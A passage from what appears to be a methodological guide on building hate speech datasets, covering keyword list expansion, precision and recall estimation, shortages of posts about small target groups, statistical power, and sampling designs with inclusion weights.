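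King and colleagues used each participant's list to collect tweets about the bombing and scored the tweets for positive or negative language. Depending on the list, the public mood in the following month looked very negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. Some lists returned tweets about the attack, and others returned messages of community spirit.

Hardly anyone listing terms for Muslims would forget "Muslim", but people could easily forget "Ahmadi", "hijabi" or "Moslem", and they have many chances to miss such terms when a search covers several groups. Even so, naming a social group is probably easier than naming everything connected with a news event.

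King and colleagues explain the result with research on memory. Seeing one word from a set helps people remember others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. People remain good at recognising suitable words. A team should therefore have several people write lists without seeing each other's, and then ask everyone to judge the combined list.

### Expanding a list by algorithm

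King and colleagues based an algorithm on this difference between recall and recognition. The computer suggests words, and a person accepts or rejects them. It would work as follows for posts about Muslims.

1. The team chooses a reference set of posts that almost certainly concern the group, such as posts containing "Muslim", and a search set of other posts, some of which may also concern it.
2. The computer trains one or more classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to tell the reference posts from a random sample of the search posts.
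3. The classifiers score every post in the search set. When one of them mistakes a search post for a reference post, the mistake is useful, because the post probably resembles those about Muslims. All posts that at least one classifier scores above a threshold form the target set.
4. The computer lists every word that occurs in more than a handful of search posts, and compares how common it is in the target set and in the rest. A word that occurs in 5 of 10 target posts and 15 of 50 others goes on the target list, because 50% is more than 30%. Words that are more common in the other posts go on a second list.
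5. The computer ranks each list by how well the words separate the target posts from the others.
6. A person reads both lists, adds good words from the first to the search, uses words from the second to exclude irrelevant posts, and runs the process again.

For the ranking, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of target posts and other posts that contain the word, and *c* and *d* the numbers that don't. The score is proportional to

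*a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)! × *c*! *d*! / (*c* + *d* + 1)!

The score is high when nearly all the posts with the word fall into one set and nearly all the posts without it fall into the other. For the word in step 4, *a* is 5, *b* is 15, *c* is 5 and *d* is 35. A word that appeared in the same five target posts but in none of the other 50 would score about 7,500 times as high.

In a test on tweets about the Boston bombing, King and colleagues ran the algorithm once, with no human help. Its top 145 words matched about as many relevant tweets as the 145 words that all 43 participants produced together, and with much better precision. But it also suggested "sad" and "cnn", which are too general to be useful, and put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the list of irrelevant words.

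This test was easy because about 30% of the search set was relevant. When the researchers reduced the share to 1%, precision dropped sharply after the first few words. Posts about any one minority usually make up a small share of a platform, so the algorithm is weakest where a team most needs help. A team could run it on a smaller pool with a higher share of relevant posts, such as a forum for the group, and then test the suggested words on the full platform. However, forum members may use different names for the group than outsiders do.

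Later methods often use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Ali and colleagues took as candidates any words whose similarity to a word already on their list was at least 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. The list grew from 749 words to between 1,006 and 1,433, depending on the embedding model, and people who checked the suggestions by hand rejected 36% of them. With the longest list, the accuracy of one simple detector rose from 79% to 85%. This suggests that the new words helped to classify posts, but it doesn't show how many relevant posts the list would find in a search.

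Embeddings are particularly weak at finding related identity terms because the names of different groups appear in similar contexts. Ali and colleagues removed "India" from their starting list partly because its nearest neighbours would be other countries. Similarly, "Christian" and "Hindu" are probably closer to "Muslim" than "Ahmadi" is.

Wankmüller's results are a further reason for caution. The study compared keyword lists with more elaborate methods on three tasks: finding German tweets about refugees, posts offensive to disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. Automatically expanding the keyword lists made the results worse more often than it improved them. With active learning, in which a model chooses which texts people label next, the average F1 score after 1,000 labelled texts was between 19 and 48 points higher than with the keyword lists. Many teams could label 1,000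 texts, although the work increases if every group needs its own model.

Language models can suggest related terms without any training data. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) tested this on 301 general search questions, none specifically about hate speech. For each question, models suggested about five alternatives to each key term and ten associated terms. Average recall was 69.6% with the key terms alone. Adding the alternatives from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 82.3%, and adding the associated terms raised it to 85.0%. For the worst tenth of questions, average recall rose from 15.9% to 45.4%.

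The expanded search improved recall, but it returned an average of 3.8 million documents per question, up from 2.1 million, when only about 228 were relevant. On these averages, the additional 1.7 million documents contained about 35 more relevant ones. Ruckdeschel and colleagues could let software filter the results, but a team that pays people to read posts can't use such a broad list without a filter.

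Model suggestions also vary from run to run. Franzese and colleagues used two of Google's Gemini models to pick out words whose status had changed over the past century from a fixed list of 522. Repeated runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20% on average, and runs of different models by about 5%. The researchers ran each model ten times, pooled each model's answers, and kept the 23 words that both models had produced, then dropped four after checking them by hand. Suggesting names for a group is a different task, but this instability is a good reason to run a model several times and to publish the prompt, the model version and all the suggestions, including rejected ones.

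### Estimating precision and recall

Testing a list requires a written rule about which posts count as relevant. A news post about the Polish government's budget contains "Polish", but many people would say it isn't about Poles as a group. Without one rule to follow, two checkers could judge such posts differently and report very different precision for the same term.

Suppose a team has a pool of 1,000,000 posts, and its list of terms for one group matches 20,000 of them. The team draws 300 matches at random and finds that 240 are relevant. The estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 84%, so about 16,000 of the 20,000 matches are relevant.

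To estimate recall, the team also has to read some of the 980,000 posts that the list did not match. It draws 400 at random and finds that two are relevant, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the list missed about 4,900 relevant posts. It matched 16,000, so its recall is 16,000 divided by 20,900, or about 77%.

That estimate depends on two posts. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the list may have missed between 600 and 17,600 relevant posts. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 96%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the precision. If the team read 4,000 unmatched posts and found 20 relevant ones, the range would narrow to between 68% and 84%. Rahman and colleagues paid 52 cents a post for three labels, and at that rate the larger check would cost about $2,100.

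Wankmüller regards recall as slightly more important than precision, because researchers can discard irrelevant posts later but can't recover the ones they missed. Recall also limits how far the hateful share of the posts found can be from the hateful share of all relevant posts. If the list has recall *r* and a share *p* of the relevant posts it finds are hateful, the hateful share of all relevant posts is between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). It is at the lower limit if none of the missed posts are hateful and at the upper limit if all of them are. If 10% of the relevant posts found are hateful, the true share is between 9.6% and 13.6% with a recall of 96%, and between 4.8% and 56.8% with a recall of 48%. The extremes are unlikely, but researchers can't rule them out without checking the missed posts.

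Recall is hardest to estimate for rare groups because the missed posts are so sparse. Suppose only 500 of the million posts concern a small religious group, and a very precise list finds 300 of them. The other 200 are among 999,700 unmatched posts, or about one in 5,000. A team that reads 400 of the unmatched posts will very likely find none of the missed ones. That result is still compatible with about 9,000 missed posts, so the team could conclude only that recall is between 3% and 100%. To find just ten missed posts, it would have to read about 50,000 unmatched posts, at a cost of roughly $26,000.

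Some checks take less work but tend to overestimate the share of relevant posts that the list catches. A team can ask someone else to write a second list independently, collect the relevant posts that match it, and calculate what share also match the first list. This share is usually too high because both writers will have thought of the obvious names. A team can also run the list over an older dataset in which people labelled the groups each post mentions. This doesn't depend on a second list, but the labellers will have missed some mentions, and the posts come from another platform, where people may use different terms.

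A third method is to score the unmatched posts with a classifier and read more of the high-scoring ones. This finds missed posts much faster. To estimate recall, the team must also read some low-scoring posts and weight each part of the pool by its size.

Each term needs its own precision check, because a single figure for the whole list mostly reflects the most common terms. If "Muslim" accounts for 15,000 of 20,000 matches and "Ahmadi" for 100, a random check of 300 will probably include only one or two posts containing "Ahmadi". An outsider should therefore look for how many posts each term matched and how many of those were checked.

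### Dropping, narrowing and adding terms

Whether to keep a term should depend on how many relevant posts only that term finds and how many posts people must read to find them, not on its precision alone. The table shows an invented example of this check for a list of terms for Native Americans.

| Term | Matches | Precision | Relevant posts that no other term finds | Posts read for each of these | Decision |
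|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Native American" | 4,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 1.3 | Keep |
| "Navajo" | 900 | 90% | 600 | 1.5 | Keep |
| "Indian" | 30,000 | 4% | 500 | 60 | Narrow |
| "natives" | 6,000 | 5% | 50 | 120 | Drop |
| "Lakota" (suggested) | 200 | 95% | 150 | 1.3 | Add |

A team should drop a term when it adds few relevant posts and no narrower pattern would work. Dropping "natives" saves 6,000 readings and loses 50 relevant posts. The team should first read some of those 50. If most are hostile posts by outsiders, dropping the term would remove a distinct kind of hate from the dataset, so it may be worth keeping the term and labelling only a sample of its matches.

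A term is worth narrowing if it adds many relevant posts but matches far more irrelevant ones. King and colleagues narrow their searches by requiring or excluding a second word. For the 2015 Paris attacks, they combined "paris" with words such as "raid" and excluded posts containing "climate" or "conference", since the city was also in the news for a climate summit. To find posts about Native Americans, a team could replace "Indian" with "American Indian", "Indian reservation" and "Indian tribe". To find posts about Black people, it could require "black" next to "people", "man", "woman" or "community".

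Requiring a second word excludes posts that contain only one of the terms. In the test by Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 37.7% of the relevant documents that the search terms could find contained only one of the terms, so no combination of terms would have found them. Requiring a second word also favours certain ways of speaking. Searching only for "black people" keeps posts that discuss Black people as a category but misses "proud to be Black", which members of the group are more likely to write.

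Exclusions can also remove relevant posts. If a team excludes every post that contains "Black Friday", it loses complaints about how shops treated Black customers that day. It is safer to ignore the phrase and keep any post in which "black" appears elsewhere.

A team should add a term when most of the posts that match only that term are relevant. Each added term means more posts to label, and sometimes changes the mix of topics in the dataset. Adding "mosque" to a list for Muslims may raise recall, but it also brings in more posts about planning disputes and news of attacks on mosques. Names for subgroups, such as "Ahmadi", change the mix less than words for buildings, clothes or festivals do.

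Additions can also make groups less comparable. If a team adds 40 terms for Muslims and three for Hindus, a difference between the two sets of posts may come from the lists. The team should look for the same kinds of term for every group: the group's own names, outsiders' names, subgroups, phrases, plurals and variant spellings. The number of terms needn't match, because some groups have more names than others. After any change, the team has to test the list on a fresh sample, because a list adjusted to fit one set of posts will look better on those posts than on the rest of the pool.

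## What to do when a group returns too few posts

Even a well-tested term list may find only a few posts about some groups. The shortage can have several causes, which may need different remedies, so a team should first find out where in the search the posts run out.

### Why some groups return so few posts

The number of useful posts a search finds is the product of four figures: the number of posts in the pool, the share that match the group's terms, the share of those matches that are relevant (the terms' precision), and the share of relevant posts with the label the team wants, such as "hateful". The invented example below compares a search for posts about Muslims with one for posts about Jains, the followers of a small Indian religion. "Jain" is also a common surname, which lowers its precision as a search term.

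| | Muslims | Jains |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the pool | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that match the terms | 1% | 0.03% |
| Matches | 10,000 | 300 |
| Precision | 96% | 40% |
| Posts about the group | 9,600 | 120 |
| Share of these that are hateful | 5% | 5% |
| Hateful posts | 480 | 6 |
| Harmless posts | 9,120 | 114 |

Excluding posts about people called Jain would raise the precision and leave the team fewer irrelevant posts to read, but the team would still have only six hateful posts.

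The simplest explanation for a shortage is that the group is small. If Jains get about as many posts per head as other religious groups, only a larger pool of posts is likely to help much. Other groups are large but rarely named. People seldom call someone "straight" or "white" when they regard that as the norm, so these groups get few posts per head even when the term list has good recall.

Poor terms can also cause a low match count, as they did for disabled people in the previous section's example. The count alone doesn't show the cause, so a team needs the recall check described in that section.

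Moderators or users may also have removed the posts. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* notes that abusive messages in particular tend to disappear over time. A team can measure this loss by saving and labeling a sample of posts as soon as they appear, trying to download them again some months later, and comparing how many hateful and harmless posts are gone.

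Finally, the team may be searching in the wrong place. Jains may discuss their religion mostly in Hindi or Gujarati, or in Facebook groups. The team can check with a small trial search in another language or on another platform.

### The imbalance in HateXplain

*HateXplain* (2020) is an example of how uneven the results can be. It used a list of hate terms to select posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, and labellers recorded which groups each post targeted. It dropped some categories because of their "low incidence" and kept only communities with at least 100 posts, which left ten. Detectors still had weak scores for Asians, one of the ten.

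Zhang and colleagues later counted 23 groups in the data. The three most common groups made up 44.4% of the labelled instances, and the ten rarest made up the 2.7% mentioned earlier. On average, a top-three group therefore had about 55 times as many instances as a bottom-ten group. The largest group had 894 times as many as the smallest.

A minimum of 100 posts is a reasonable rule, but anyone who reads only the results for the ten communities could easily forget the others.

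### What small numbers do to a score

Suppose a detector flags 2 of 20 harmless posts about Jains. Its measured false positive rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so 20 posts are too few to tell whether the detector works well. If it flags 20 of 200, the rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%.

Comparing two groups takes more posts than that. The table shows roughly how many harmless posts each group needs for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are as given.

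| True false positive rates | Harmless posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 75 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |

Extra posts about the common group can make up for only part of a shortage in the rare one. To tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, the rare group would still need roughly 200 posts even if the common group had unlimited posts. Measuring the share of hateful posts that a detector misses requires its own sample of hateful posts, of a similar size if the rates are similar. To measure a single rate, Zhang and colleagues use the standard figure of 385 posts, which is enough to estimate any rate to within 5 percentage points.

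*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) gives a much larger number. If a system's measured accuracy differs by 5 points between two kinds of sentence, researchers would need more than 11,903 examples to be 95% confident that the system is biased. The largest test set of the relevant kind had 3,160, enough to confirm only a gap of 9.75 points or more. But the calculation uses a very cautious bound and assumes that the results vary as much as mathematically possible. If the two error rates are 5% and 10%, the same formula requires only about 980 examples in total. Ethayarajh's broader conclusion, that many bias tests are too small to detect anything but flagrant bias, doesn't depend on the 11,903 figure.

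*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be before it can be detected in a group of a given size. The calculation is about unfavourable decisions in general, but it can be adapted to false positives. If a detector flags 5% of all harmless posts, it would have to flag at least 4 of the 20 about Jains, or 20%, before a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level could show that harmless posts about Jains are flagged more often. With 100 posts, it would have to flag at least 10.

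Some common ways of calculating intervals also fail when groups are small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against relying on the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the same posts, when samples are extremely small. If a detector flags none of 20 posts, it flags none in any redrawn sample either, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives 0% to 17%.

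All these figures assume that the labels are correct. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a detector on 1,922 HateXplain posts, and its predictions differed from the labels on 597. Two reviewers with experience in hate speech detection considered 335 of those 597 labels doubtful. They didn't review the other posts, so the number of doubtful labels among those is unknown. One wrong label matters much more in a small group than in a large one. If one of the two flagged posts about Jains is really hateful, the false positive rate for that group falls from 10% to about 5%.

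### Whether one group's posts can stand in for another's

A team with too few posts about one group might try training a detector on posts about another. The ten-group experiment by Yoder and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tests this most directly. Each group's hateful posts came in equal numbers from the four source datasets, and the harmless posts either named no target or named the same group. The researchers trained on 60% of the posts, tested on the other 40%, and averaged the results of five training runs. The table shows the F1 scores for five of the groups.

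| Trained on hate against | Training posts | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | Christians | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5,080 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 51.5 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Christians | 1,816 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Women | 27,960 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| Men | 1,832 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 33.0 | 39.9 | 47.2 |

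Yoder and colleagues fixed the share of hateful posts at 30%. At that rate, a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 46. The full results include 90 scores where the training and test groups differed, and only ten of them were higher than this baseline. Posts about one group are therefore usually a poor substitute for posts about another.

Posts about another group can sometimes substitute, though. The detector trained on hate against women scored 58.6 on hate against men, compared with 47.2 for the detector trained on hate against men. On hate against Christians, the detector trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs nearly matched the one trained on hate against Christians. In both cases the substitute had many more training posts, which may matter as much as any similarity between the groups, although Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had a large effect. Transfer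 can also work in only one direction. Training on hate against Muslims and Arabs gave a score of 57.3 on hate against Jews, but the reverse gave 25.5.

Pooling groups by category gave better results. A detector trained on hate about race scored 73.7 on hate about religion, close to the 78.5 scored by a detector trained on religion. On gender and sexuality, it scored only 41.8, compared with 70.9 for a detector trained on that category. A team short of posts about Jains could reasonably add posts about ethnic groups and other religions to its training data.

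*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) proposes a benchmark that would help explain such failures. Some of its tests combine a kind of attack that was in the detector's training data with a target that wasn't, while others do the reverse.

### Finding more real posts

The next table compares four ways of collecting 430 hateful posts about Jains, the group from the earlier example of an invented search. The costs are again based on 52 cents a post for three labels.

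| Method | Pool needed | Matches to label | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms, larger pool | 72 million | 21,500 | $11,000 |
| Exclusions that raise precision to 80% | 72 million | 10,750 | $5,600 |
| New terms that double the matches at the same precision | 36 million | 21,500 | $11,000 |
| A platform where 30% of posts about Jains are hateful | 12 million | 3,600 | $1,900 |

**A larger pool or a longer period** is the safest choice if the team can get the posts, because it changes neither the terms nor the platform. But it adds posts about every group, so the imbalance remains. *ParsHate* (2026) covers ten years of Persian tweets, yet political hate still dominates it, and detectors were particularly bad at identifying the rarer target groups. A longer period also mixes older vocabulary and moderation rules with current ones.

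**Adding terms** helps if the list has poor recall, but it does little for a group that people rarely mention. New terms are also often less precise than the old ones, and labelling then costs more than the estimate in the table.

**Another platform** can have a much higher share of hateful posts. In HateXplain, 47% of the Gab posts were hateful (5,227 of 11,093), compared with 8% of the Twitter posts (708 of 9,055). Gab therefore supplied 88% of the hateful posts but 41% of the rest. A detector trained on such a mixture could learn to recognise the style of Gab instead of hate. A team should therefore collect both hateful and harmless posts about the group from each platform, and report scores for each platform separately.

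Active learning can reduce the labelling, but it may also reproduce the original shortage. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tried to detect hate against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training comments in Measuring Hate Speech. They began with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 comments from outside the target class, then used different methods to choose another 1,000 to label. The detector found 17% of the hate against other religions when the additional comments were chosen at random, but only 2% when they were the ones the model classified with the least certainty, apparently because it already classified hate against other religions as harmless with high certainty.

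The best method chose comments that looked least like those already labelled. It found 101 hateful comments about religion, 94 of them about groups other than Muslims. The detector identified 55% of the hate against other religions, but more than four in five of the comments that each detector flagged were false alarms. The test set also had only 63 hateful comments about the seven other religious groups, including one about Mormons, so Silcock and Löwe reported a combined figure, which can't show whether the method worked for any particular religion.

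### Quotas and merged groups

A quota can balance the groups in a dataset, but it doesn't provide more posts for a group that has too few. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cut ten target groups to the size of the smallest, leaving 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful posts for each. It used posts about a single group where possible, and made up shortages with posts about several groups, which it relabelled as being about one.

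This works when the smallest group still has hundreds of posts. In the example with Jains, it would leave six hateful posts for each group and discard 474 about Muslims. A better use of quotas is to label every match for the rare group and only as many as needed for the common one.

Merging small groups gives a larger sample but changes which group is being measured. In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on entries that people had written to trick earlier detectors. Its accuracy was 81% for Black people and 73% for women, but only 41% for Black women. Reporting only the first two figures would have hidden the low accuracy for Black women.

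Shah and colleagues reported results for any group with at least 25 test posts. Even if only 25 test posts were about Black women, the confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 21% to 61%, so the accuracy gap is probably real. Black women and East Asians each had 144 training posts, but accuracy for East Asians was 74%, so more training data alone might not close the gap.

Merging is safest when the groups face similar hate and the team keeps the original labels. Merging Jains with other religious groups is reasonable for training, but in a test score the larger group can hide errors on the smaller one. If a detector flags 20 of 400 harmless posts about Hindus and 8 of 20 about Jains, the merged false positive rate is 6.7%, although the rate for Jains is 40%. NaijaHate also merged some groups. Readers of any merged score should ask for the counts for each group.

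### Written and generated posts

People can write as many examples as a team needs, as they did for HateCheck. Software can produce them faster, and several studies have measured how well that works. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* expanded 1,000 real posts to about 31,000 in different ways. The simplest methods were to repeat the posts or to replace, insert, move or delete words in them. The table gives F1 scores for hateful posts, and the methods in its last two rows use T5, an older Google language model.

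| Training data | All targets | Origin | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 65.2 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 69.8 | 54.5 |
| The same posts repeated | 65.3 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Real posts and word edits | 71.4 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| Real posts and generated text | 69.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 77.1 | 58.4 |
| Real posts, word edits and generated text | 72.2 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 58.8 |

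The combination raised the score for religion by 14.3 points, but repeating the real posts alone raised it by 8.6. A study that compares generated data only with the original small dataset can therefore attribute to generation a gain that repeating the posts would also produce. Word edits did better than generated text alone in every column and used a small fraction of the computation. Generating text for all the methods tested took about 500 hours and produced 8 million texts.

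When the researchers specified a category such as religion or age, only 36% to 66% of the generated texts were about that category, depending on the model and method. So a team has to check generated posts before counting them towards a group's quota. The models in this study were small even for 2024, and newer ones probably follow such specifications better.

The much larger generated dataset by Zhang and colleagues solves the coverage problem. In its balanced training set, the largest of the 34 groups has only about 1.17 times as many texts as the smallest. Generating the 791,000 texts cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours of computing on graphics processors, before labelling. Six models and moderation tools voted on each label, and in a check of 400 texts, their labels matched those of the majority of human raters 87% of the time. Raters thought 59% of the generated texts were written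 by humans.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it is better to generate texts only about the groups that a detector handles badly. For 12 such groups, a small language model had an average F1 of 28.1 without training, 55.6 after training on roughly 2,000 texts about the group being tested, and 79.9 after training on 67,000 texts about all 34 groups. Most of the gain from 55.6 to 79.9 may come from the larger amount of data, because covering all 34 groups instead of one or five raised F1 by only about 2 points when the researchers kept the number of texts the same. The paper also reports a gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups, but that compares 2,000 texts with 10,000.

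The test texts for those 12 groups were also generated, which makes them easier for a detector trained on generated texts. One detector trained only on the new dataset scored 88.9 on that test but about 71 on both HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, which contain posts written by people. So generated posts are a reasonable way to fill gaps in training data, but a team should test its detector on real posts.

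If a test has to use generated posts, variants of the same post shouldn't count as separate evidence. *SoftHateBench* has two reworded versions of each of its 4,745 basic items. A detector that misses one version will often miss the others, so 20 basic items and their variants provide much less evidence about a group than 60 unrelated posts would.

### When to report no result

Sometimes none of these remedies yields enough posts. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares two ways of judging a model. One assumes the model is unfair until the data show otherwise, and the other assumes it is fair. With a very small group, the data often can't overturn either assumption, so the verdict depends on which one the researchers started with. For example, if a team accepts a false positive rate of up to 15%, a detector that flags 2 out of 20 harmless posts can't be shown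 to meet or fail that standard.

When a group returns too few posts, the team should not report a score for it. The team should set the minimum number of posts before seeing any results and base it on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, as the organisers of a competition by Google's Jigsaw unit did when they set a minimum group size. If it chooses the minimum afterwards, it may be tempted to keep the small groups with good scores and drop the rest. The group should stay in the results table with its number of posts and a note that there were too few to measure. If the team removes the row, readers may assume that the overall score applies to that group too.

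A team may also be able to report one kind of error but not the other. In the invented example, finding 430 harmless posts about Jains would take a pool of about 3.8 million posts and $600 of labelling, while finding 430 hateful ones would take 72 million posts and $11,000. Many teams could therefore measure how often a detector wrongly flags posts about Jains, even if they couldn't measure how much hate against Jains it misses.

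## Choosing which posts to annotate

For widely discussed groups, a search returns far more posts than a team can label. The team then needs a rule for choosing which ones to label, and that rule affects the dataset as much as the term list does.

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

A post's inclusion probability is the chance that the team's rule selects it. If a team draws 100 posts at random from a pool of 10,000, each post in the pool has an inclusion probability of 1%. Each selected post then represents 100 posts, so it should count 100 times in any estimate about the whole pool. A post's weight is this number, which equals one divided by its inclusion probability.

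In the invented example below, a pool contains 12,700 posts about Muslims. A team searches for three terms and labels 100 matches for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every match is relevant and contains only one of the terms.

| Posts about Muslims | Number | Labelled | Inclusion probability | Weight | Hateful among labelled | Estimated hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "Muslim" | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
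| Contain "hijabi" | 500 | 100 | 20% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Contain "Mohammedan" | 200 | 100 | 50% | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Contain none of these | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | none | – | unknown |

Of the 300 labelled posts, 75 are hateful, or 25%. This rate is much too high for the matches as a whole, because "Mohammedan" supplies a third of the labelled posts but under 2% of the matches. With the weights, which correct for the equal quotas, the estimate is 670 hateful posts out of 10,700, or 6.3%.

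They can't do the same for the 2,000 posts that match no term, because these posts have an inclusion probability of zero and one divided by zero is undefined. No labelled post represents them either. The hateful share of all posts about Muslims could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the 2,000 are hateful, to 21%, if all of them are. Labelling every match would not narrow this range.

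To narrow it, the team has to label some unmatched posts. Suppose the pool has a million posts, and the team draws 4,000 of the 989,300 unmatched ones at random. Each sampled post then represents about 247 unmatched posts, so a single hateful post about Muslims among them would add about 247 to the estimate of 670. The estimate now covers the whole pool, but it depends heavily on a few posts.

Unequal quotas also make the estimate of the hateful share of all matches somewhat less precise. In the example, the 300 labelled posts give an estimate about as precise as 140 posts drawn at random from the matches would. This loss is acceptable if the team also wants to compare the terms.

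In real data, many posts match several terms, so they have several chances of being selected. If the team draws separately for each term, a post containing both "Muslim" and "hijabi" has an inclusion probability of 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%. To calculate this, the team must record every term in a post, not just the terms used to find it. Anyone who wants to reweight a published dataset needs that record, along with the number of posts each term matched and the number drawn.

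### What each design leaves out

In the table, the pool means all the posts that a team has collected or can search.

| Design | Posts with no chance of selection |
|---|---|
| All matches for a list of identity terms | Posts without a listed term |
| A fixed number of matches per term | Posts without a listed term |
| Identity term combined with a slur | Posts that lack either one |
| Keyword sample plus random sample | None in the pool |
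| Boosted random sampling | None in the pool |
| Posts that a detector flags | Posts that it doesn't flag |
| Active learning | Posts that the model ranks too low in every round |
| Pooling | Posts that every detector scores below the threshold |

**Labelling all matches** is practical only when there are few of them. It needs no weights, but common terms dominate the dataset. In the example above, posts containing "Muslim" would make up 93% of it.

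**A fixed number per term** prevents this. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method for part of a dataset of YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria, drawing 20 comments for each keyword, or all of them when there were fewer. But the sample then depends on how finely the team divides its list. A team that enters "lesbian" and "lesbians" as separate terms doubles the quota for lesbians.

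Selecting posts that contain both an identity term and a slur gives a high share of hateful posts, but it leaves out politely worded hostility and most harmless mentions of the group. A detector trained on such posts could learn to treat naming the group as a sign of hate.

**Adding a random sample** gives every post in the pool some chance of being annotated. For each country, Koch and colleagues labelled 1,500 comments from the keyword search, 1,500 drawn at random from all the comments, and 200 that contained no keyword. About 66% of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with 24% to 35% of the random ones, depending on the country.

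The mixture also made comments about gender look more negative. Among those whose attitude most labellers agreed on, 46% were negative in the full dataset but only 18% in the random part. Koch and colleagues therefore used only the random part to estimate how common such comments are. Even those estimates don't cover comments on smaller channels, because the pool came only from the 5,000 channels with the most subscribers in each country.

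Founta and colleagues mixed 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 strongly negative ones that contained offensive words, and called this **boosted random sampling**. They drew the tweets from a pool of 32 million, collected over 11 days in 2017 from a stream of 1% of all Twitter traffic. In equal-sized samples from the two parts, almost half the labels in the boosted part were "abusive" or "hateful", compared with about 4% in the random part. At those rates, the 10,000 boosted tweets included more abusive and hateful tweets than the 70,000 random ones.

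Without weighting, Founta and colleagues' full dataset contains too many angry tweets with offensive words. They describe the dataset as unbiased, but that is true only of the random part. Before sampling, they also removed retweets, suspected spam, very short tweets and tweets in other languages, so even the random part can't represent those.

### Choosing posts with a detector

A detector can find hateful posts that contain no listed word, but it misses others. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, describe a competition in English, German and Hindi whose organisers wanted to rely less on hand-made word lists. The organisers trained deliberately weak detectors on older datasets and ran them on archived tweets from May 2019. They kept the tweets that the detectors flagged and added a random 5% of the rest. This gave each unflagged tweet a 1 in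 20 chance of selection instead of none, and therefore a weight of 20.

The detectors flagged about 7% of the English tweets, 24% of the Hindi ones and 1% of the German ones. Since the organisers used different training data for each language, these differences may reflect the detectors more than how people tweet. Much of what the English detector found was ordinary swearing. Labellers marked 1,856 of the English training tweets as hateful, offensive or profane, but 1,377 of these were only profane and 158 were hateful.

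*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a more systematic version. Researchers sort all posts into bands by detector score, label a random sample from each band, and weight the results by band size. Because people assign the labels, an inaccurate or unfair detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as researchers label some posts from every band, including the lowest.

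Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used a similar method to build the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. They estimated how likely each comment was to mention an identity group and how hateful it was. They then sorted the comments into five strata, one for comments that mentioned no group and four for comments that mentioned one and had a low, moderate, high or very high hate score. They oversampled the low, high and very high strata and undersampled the other two, but gave every comment some chance of selection.

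This is probably the best general design for a team that can score a whole pool. It collects supportive posts about a group as well as hateful ones, and the weights can restore the original proportions.

Active learning makes such weights very hard to calculate. The model ranks the posts again after each round of labelling, so a post's chance of selection depends on all the labels so far. Active learning is therefore better suited to collecting training data than to measuring what is on a platform.

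### How NaijaHate combined the designs

NaijaHate, the dataset of Nigerian tweets, is useful for comparing sampling designs because Tonneau and colleagues applied several to the same collection. They began with the tweets of 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, and drew two random samples of 100 million tweets each, one for choosing training tweets and the other for choosing test tweets.

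The 89 hate words came from earlier lexicons, online dictionaries and Nigerian colleagues. Eighty-four were insults in English, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, including general ones such as "stupid" and "liar". The other five joined the name of a community with an insult. The researchers combined these words with names for 12 communities: Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Fulani, herdsmen (which in Nigeria refers to Fulani herders), Christians, Muslims, northerners, southerners, easterners, women and LGBTQ+ people.

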